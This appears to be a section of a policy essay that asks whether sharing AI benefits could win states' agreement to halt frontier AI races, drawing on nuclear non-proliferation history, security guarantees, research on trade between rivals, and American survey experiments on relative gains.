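C is easy to satisfy but has little to bargain with. A leader shares with a contender because the contender might otherwise race, which C can't threaten to do. C may have something else to offer, such as minerals, data, a large market or a vote in the United Nations, or it may benefit from the two leading powers competing for friends. So far the sums have been small. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million to help developing countries use AI, while by one estimate cited by Dennis and colleagues, the computing for a single frontier training run will cost up to $1 billion by 2027.

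If leaders pay only the countries that might race, other countries have a reason to start their own programmes so that somebody will pay them to stop. Offering benefits to every country that accepts the rules would avoid this, but it would cost more and include many countries that were never going to build frontier AI.

If A and B both stop, C loses its 20 in spillovers, though it had no AI to give up. It also escapes its share of the harm, so it might well welcome the agreement. But C may have no part in the decision. A United Nations report found that 118 countries had joined none of seven major agreements and declarations on AI made outside the UN.

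## What past bargains and experiments show

Governments have struck similar bargains over nuclear weapons. They have provided countries that might otherwise have built a bomb with civilian technology, which mostly has absolute value, and military protection, which addresses their position relative to other states. Rival states have also had to decide whether to keep trading when the other side gained more, and researchers have asked ordinary citizens how they feel about such deals.

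### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promised in return to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Article IV of the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members able to help others develop it must do so, with special consideration for poorer countries. Hymans (2011) traces the idea to "Atoms for Peace", a programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. American officials still present this help as a reward for staying within the rules, as Ford (2018) did in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a speech to ministers in Vienna.

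Most of what Article IV offers, such as machines that treat cancer with radiation, has absolute value, but the article does nothing to protect a country that fears its neighbour's army.

The rest of the treaty does more to protect a state's position relative to others. If Argentina and Brazil both stay without nuclear weapons, neither falls behind the other. But each is as far behind the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises as it would be if it had renounced the weapons alone. About 190 countries have joined the treaty and only nine have nuclear weapons, but those totals don't show whether reactors, protection or their neighbours' restraint persuaded countries to go without them.

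### Did civilian help restrain weapons programmes?

Civilian nuclear help can bring a country closer to a bomb. Physicists who run a research reactor learn skills that a weapons programme needs, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for warheads. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

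Fuhrmann's statistical study *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. But at most a few dozen countries have ever seriously considered building a bomb, so a handful of cases can have a large effect on the estimate.

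In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) pointed out that earlier research had left out the most widely available source of nuclear help, the International Atomic Energy Agency's Technical Cooperation programme. They found that countries were more likely to pursue weapons if the agency had helped them with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel. The agency also helps with cancer treatment and crop breeding, but that help is much less useful for making a bomb.

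Hymans uses the case of Yugoslavia to argue the opposite, that international cooperation can subtly hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. For example, scientists who train abroad may find better jobs there and not come home. A single case can show that this effect is possible, but not how common it is.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* gives another reason to doubt that reactors lead to bombs. Power reactors make a country more able to build a weapon, but outside pressure can offset the danger. Foreign governments watch a country with reactors more closely, and sanctions hurt it more because it needs imported fuel and equipment. If so, civilian technology restrains a country partly by making it depend on things others can cut off. A state that relied on a rival's AI for its hospitals would be in a similar position.

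### Who accepts the offer

None of these comparisons is an experiment, because countries don't receive reactors at random. The comparisons have what researchers call a *selection problem*, since countries that accept civilian help may never have wanted a bomb.

Suppose that, of 100 countries, 20 are determined to pursue a bomb whatever they are offered and the other 80 have no interest in one. The table shows two ways they might receive civilian help, which by assumption has no effect on any of them.

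| Who receives help | Recipients that pursue a bomb | Other countries that pursue a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 70 uninterested and 10 determined countries | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 20 uninterested and 15 determined countries | 15 of 35 (43%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

It would be wrong to conclude from the top row that help cuts the pursuit of weapons by three-quarters, or from the bottom row that help multiplies it by more than five.

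Real suppliers choose recipients for strategic reasons. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons explained who got help. He argues that suppliers wanted to strengthen their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also wanted to strengthen other democracies.

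This could bias the results in either direction. An enemy's enemy has a dangerous rival by definition, so it is more likely than most countries to want a bomb, which would make civilian help look more harmful than it is. An ally may already have protection, which would make the help look more restraining than it is.

Restraint can also come before help. Countries that disagree with American foreign policy tend to get more assistance from the international agency after they make large concessions on nuclear weapons. Researchers can adjust for observable threats and alliances, but not for what a government privately wants.

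### Security guarantees

A security guarantee more directly addresses the fear of falling behind. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees significantly reduced recipients' inclination to seek nuclear weapons.

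The South Korean case shows how this might work. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. President Park Chung-hee then started a secret weapons programme and tried to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium. Washington threatened to withhold finance for South Korean power reactors and to reconsider the alliance, and in 1976 Seoul cancelled the purchase. Interest in a bomb revived when President Carter announced plans to withdraw more troops.

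Washington had threatened to take away both kinds of value, so the cancellation alone can't show which mattered more. But South Korean interest rose when American protection looked doubtful, which suggests that fear of losing that protection was an important part of the motive.

The evidence on security guarantees also has a selection problem, though one that may make it stronger. The United States mostly protects countries that face real threats, which are the most likely to want a bomb. If guarantees did nothing, their recipients should seek nuclear weapons more often than other countries. But a government that trusts Washington enough to accept protection may already have been less determined to build a bomb.

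Monteiro and Debs (2014) also stress protection. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, they argue that only very powerful states and weak states without an ironclad guarantee of protection decide that a bomb is essential to their security. A guarantee could therefore satisfy South Korea, but probably no one could have offered the Soviet Union a convincing one.

Some threatened states don't want every form of protection. Dan Reiter argues in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* that a commitment reduces a state's fear of *abandonment*, being left without help in a war. But some commitments, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its soil, can increase its fear of *entrapment*, being dragged by an ally into an unwanted war. A survey experiment in Britain found that credible American nuclear guarantees made people more afraid of entrapment and more willing to invest in British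 nuclear weapons. Britain already has such weapons, so its citizens may react differently from people in a country that would have to build its first.

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads, which it could not launch independently. In return it received fuel for its power reactors, financial help, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia still seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine's experience shows that a state can receive the absolute benefits of a bargain and still lose badly on position. It is not evidence against mutual defence treaties, because the assurances were much weaker and no signatory had promised to fight for Ukraine.

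### Which motives the offers reached

The American political scientist Scott Sagan distinguished three motives in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). A government may fear a foreign threat. Politicians, scientists or officers may want a bomb for their own careers and budgets. Or the country may want the status that a bomb brings. The three often occur together. When India carried out its 1974 test, its neighbour China had nuclear weapons, but India's prime minister was also unpopular, and the test briefly improved her standing at home.

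Civilian technology and guarantees affect these motives differently. The table is an inference from how each offer works, and the statistical studies did not test it.

| Motive | Civilian nuclear technology | Security guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Leaves the threat in place and may make a bomb easier to build | Reduces the threat if the recipient believes the promise |
| Domestic politics | Gives scientists and energy ministries peaceful work, but may also make them more powerful | Weakens the case for a bomb, but foreign bases may be unpopular |
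| Prestige | Offers some status through modern industry and science | May hurt pride by making dependence visible |

North Korea sought nuclear weapons for security, but the main offer to it was civilian. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, until the agreement collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The reactors were still far from finished, and the suppliers never delivered them. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Absolute benefits may have delayed its weapons program, but nobody knows what full delivery would have achieved.

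Washington has also tried to offer countries nuclear power without the ability to make their own fuel, which is the part that helps most with building a bomb. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* covers such attempts. The United Arab Emirates agreed not to make fuel as part of a 2009 civilian nuclear cooperation agreement, and Taiwan accepted the same condition later. Both rely on the United States for their security, so the promise of reactors may not have been what persuaded them.

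An AI version of this bargain would offer a country medical and scientific services but not the means to train frontier models. The nuclear record suggests that it would appeal most to countries that already felt safe. Reactors have never been a good substitute for protection or for limits on a rival, so a contender that feared its rival would probably also want one or the other.

### Trade between likely enemies

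A state that trades with its rival makes the rival richer. If governments cared more about relative position than about their own gains, we would expect them to stop trading with countries they might have to fight.

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, examined how Britain kept trading with Germany before the First World War, and the United States with Japan before the Second. He concludes that differences in economic gains matter little for security when there are several great powers. A state can then rarely make itself safer by cutting off a rival, because alliances shift and the rival can trade with somebody else. Economic conflict can also turn a potential enemy into a real one.

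Liberman also thinks earlier researchers exaggerated how much states care about relative gains, because they confused two reasons for restricting trade. Britain might put a tariff on German steel to weaken the German army or to protect British steelworkers, and only the first reason is about security.

Two cases are a small sample, and both ended in war. The United States was still supplying most of Japan's oil in early 1941, but cut off the supply that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. This supports Liberman's warning about economic conflict, but it also shows that a government may tolerate a rival's gains for years and then quickly decide that it can't.

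Trade can continue even during a war. *Sleeping with the Enemy* compares trade before, during and after wars for seven pairs of states since 1870, and finds that in most cases war had no significant effect on trade. This is a very small sample. In 2001, Charles Anderton and John Carter applied a similar method to more pairs and found that wars between major powers usually did disrupt trade.

### Why a rival's gains may not matter

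*When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?* (Morrow 1997) uses a formal model to explain why rivals might accept unequal gains. A state that fears its partner's new wealth can spend some of its own gain on arms. It is still better off trading unless it has to spend the entire gain this way.

Suppose a deal brings A 10 a year and its rival B 30, and B spends 5% of its gain on weapons. B's military budget goes up by 1.5. If A matches that, it still has 8.5 left. A would lose from the deal only if B spent more than a third of its gain on weapons. More generally, if matching costs A the same as it costs B, A gains from the deal as long as

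B's gain / A's gain < 1 / m

where m is the share of its gain that B spends on weapons. When m is 5%, B would have to gain more than 20 times as much as A before A should refuse. Morrow therefore concludes that relative gains should not block trade even between rivals, and that the realists' conclusion doesn't follow from their own premises.

That conclusion depends on A being able to match B's new weapons at a reasonable cost. If A had to spend 5 to offset every 1 that B spent, A would have only 2.5 of its own gain left when B spent 5% of its gain, and would lose from the deal once B spent more than about 6.7%. If B used its wealth to buy a weapon that A couldn't offset at any price, the argument would fail.

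In *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, Mariya Grinberg argues that a state at war decides what to trade with its enemy partly by how long the enemy needs to turn the gains into military power. Trade is safer when this takes longer. A state bans more products if it expects a long war, because the enemy has more time to benefit, or as the war becomes a threat to its survival.

*Trade in War*, a book that develops the same theory, adds the revenue that a state would lose by stopping trade. The two considerations give four cases:

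| | Enemy benefits quickly | Enemy benefits slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping trade loses a lot of revenue | Trade | Trade |
| Stopping trade loses little revenue | No trade | Trade |

### Whether the trade lessons apply to AI

Liberman's reasons apply best to countries outside the main rivalry. If France withholds an AI service from Brazil, Brazil can probably buy something similar elsewhere. The race between the United States and China is closer to the two-state contest in which Snidal found relative gains to be a real obstacle to cooperation. China can't easily replace the most advanced American chips, so cutting it off does more than send its business to another supplier.

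Morrow's reasoning applies to AI as long as a state can answer its rival's gains in time. A cheaper cancer drug may free up some money in B's budget, but A will have years to respond. A frontier model that finds flaws in A's computer networks could help B's army within days, and extra spending by A might not fix them quickly enough. If AI also speeds up its own progress, the cost of catching up could rise every month.

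Grinberg's theory therefore suggests treating the parts of AI differently. Medicines, crop research and accounting software help an enemy's army slowly, so rivals should be willing to trade them even when they distrust each other, but chips can help it much faster. American governments have restricted sales of advanced chips to China while leaving most other trade in place, which is roughly what the theory predicts. But the theory is about trade between states at war, and one policy that fits it is weak evidence. The revenue from chip sales also pays for American research, which is an argument for allowing some sales.

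All these studies are about states that make a rival richer while getting richer themselves. British merchants, for example, didn't have to give up anything to keep selling to Germany. A state that renounces frontier AI gives up a gain of its own, so the trade evidence is more useful for judging benefit-sharing than for judging a halt.

### Would citizens rather win or do well?

Survey researchers can do what historians can't, and change one part of a bargain while leaving the rest alone. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, did this with a sample of 2,350 people that closely represented the American population. In December 2013 they gave each person one of three versions of a trade policy:

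- the United States gained jobs and its trading partner lost them
- the United States lost jobs and its partner gained them
- both countries gained jobs

People cared a great deal about what happened to their own country. Support was 69% higher when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them. Only 22% were in favour when one American would lose a job and 1,000 foreigners would gain jobs.

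That result shows that Americans put Americans first, but not that they care about being ahead. To test for that, Mutz and Kim compared the two versions in which the United States gained jobs. If people wanted a relative advantage, they should have preferred the version in which the partner lost. On average they did not, since support was 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

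However, this average combined people with different preferences. Psychologists call support for hierarchy between social groups *social dominance orientation*. People above the midpoint on this measure preferred the partner to lose jobs, while those below it preferred both countries to gain. The half of the sample who had earlier said that trade helps one country and hurts the other also preferred the partner to lose. Researchers cannot assign such beliefs at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these results.

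The design is also weak because it mixes advantage with harm. A policy that puts foreigners out of work gives the United States an advantage but also hurts people. Someone who wanted the advantage but disliked the harm might give it the same score as a policy that helped both countries.

An online experiment in August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, separated absolute from positional value. The researchers told some of their 1,733 American respondents that removing import limits would help both Americans and Chinese. They told others the same thing, but added that the Chinese would gain significantly more. The added information lowered average support for removing the limits by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When the partner was an unnamed "Country X", support fell by only 0.29 points, which could have been due to chance.

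Other respondents read about new import limits that would help Americans and hurt foreigners. When the foreigners' losses were larger, support fell by 0.57 if the foreigners were Chinese and by 0.80 if they came from Country X. If people simply wanted to be ahead, support should have risen. Many said they didn't want to make others suffer. The respondents were volunteers from an online marketplace, not a random sample, although adjusting for age, sex, education and party didn't change the main results.

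So these Americans disliked it when China gained more than they did, but they also disliked gaining at the expense of Chinese people. In an older experiment by David Rousseau, Americans were likewise more willing to accept major gains for Canada or Russia than for China or Japan. Relative position seems to matter mainly when the other country is a serious rival.

Whether a country is rising or declining may also matter. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel surveys in China and the United States, and argue in a draft paper that unequal gains worry citizens of the declining power more than citizens of the rising one. If this applies to AI, Americans might become less willing to share it as China catches up, just when China has more reason to talk as an equal.

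### What people say about AI

Americans generally want their country to lead in AI, but how strongly depends on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed in spring 2025 rated American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 43% called leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all.

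Neither survey shows whether people want the benefits of AI or the advantage over China. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. The researchers infer that many Americans mostly want the opportunities AI offers, which would be an absolute motive. This is reasonable, but people who know AI well might also value a lead for its military uses.

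In other polls, voters had to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that most would accept stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In March, Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar preference in a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups that campaigns on AI. A June survey, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found 86% support for a guaranteed off switch.

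These results don't contradict RAND's, since a person can want to lead and still want rules more. But the results are weak evidence of support for a halt. The off-switch question included no tradeoff for the respondent, and "stricter rules" could mean anything from safety tests to a ban. A campaign group that pays for a poll also has an interest in the result.

People can support conflicting goals. A 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how Americans respond to different arguments about an AI arms race. In the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they conclude that warning people about the dangers of a race requires explaining the trade-offs between policies.

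A better test would describe the same halt in two ways. Half the respondents would read that only the United States was stopping, and the other half that China was stopping too, with inspectors in both countries. If 30% supported the halt in the first group and 55% in the second, the 25-point difference would come from China's participation, which makes a halt safer and stops the United States from falling behind. To separate those effects, the researchers would need further versions that kept the risk of catastrophe the same. They could also tell some respondents to expect new medicines from existing AI, to see how much an absolute benefit adds to support.

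### From public opinion to government policy

A survey can show how hard a deal would be to defend at home. This matters most in a democracy, especially the United States, where a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Surveys are less informative about China, whose leaders don't face competitive national elections.

Even in a democracy, voters may take their views from their leaders. In the Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. President Trump's talk of dominance may have persuaded some of those Republicans, and another president could change their minds. Opinions about a treaty that nobody has written yet are probably even easier to change.

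Officials also know things that the public does not. In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought the United States was, whereas most published assessments put American companies ahead. Someone who believes China is ahead might support a joint halt to stop falling behind, while an official who believes the United States is ahead might see it as giving up a lead.

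### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

In all three bodies of evidence, people and governments accept some gains by other countries. Countries accept reactors that their neighbours also have, rivals trade for years, and the average American supports a policy that creates jobs in both countries. Objections grow when the other country is a rival whose gains look threatening. South Korea wanted a bomb because of North Korea, and Americans minded unequal gains more when the partner was China.

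The findings conflict on how much a rival's larger gain matters when it poses no immediate threat. Morrow and Liberman expect states to tolerate it, but Americans in the 2018 experiment became less supportive once they heard that China would gain more. Governments may weigh such gains more calmly than voters do, or the historical cases may come from periods when rivals seemed less dangerous than China now seems to Americans.

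The nuclear researchers also disagree about whether help with civilian nuclear programs makes weapons more likely. They are debating what the technology enables, while the trade studies are mostly about what extra income enables. A negotiator might share too much AI hardware by relying only on the trade studies, or refuse to share even a cancer drug by relying only on Fuhrmann.

The evidence on protection is also divided. Bleek and Lorber found that guarantees of protection made governments less inclined to seek a bomb, but in the British experiment, they made citizens want more weapons. Both findings can be true if governments value protection more than their voters do. In that case, a government that gave up frontier AI in exchange for a guarantee would have to defend an unpopular bargain.
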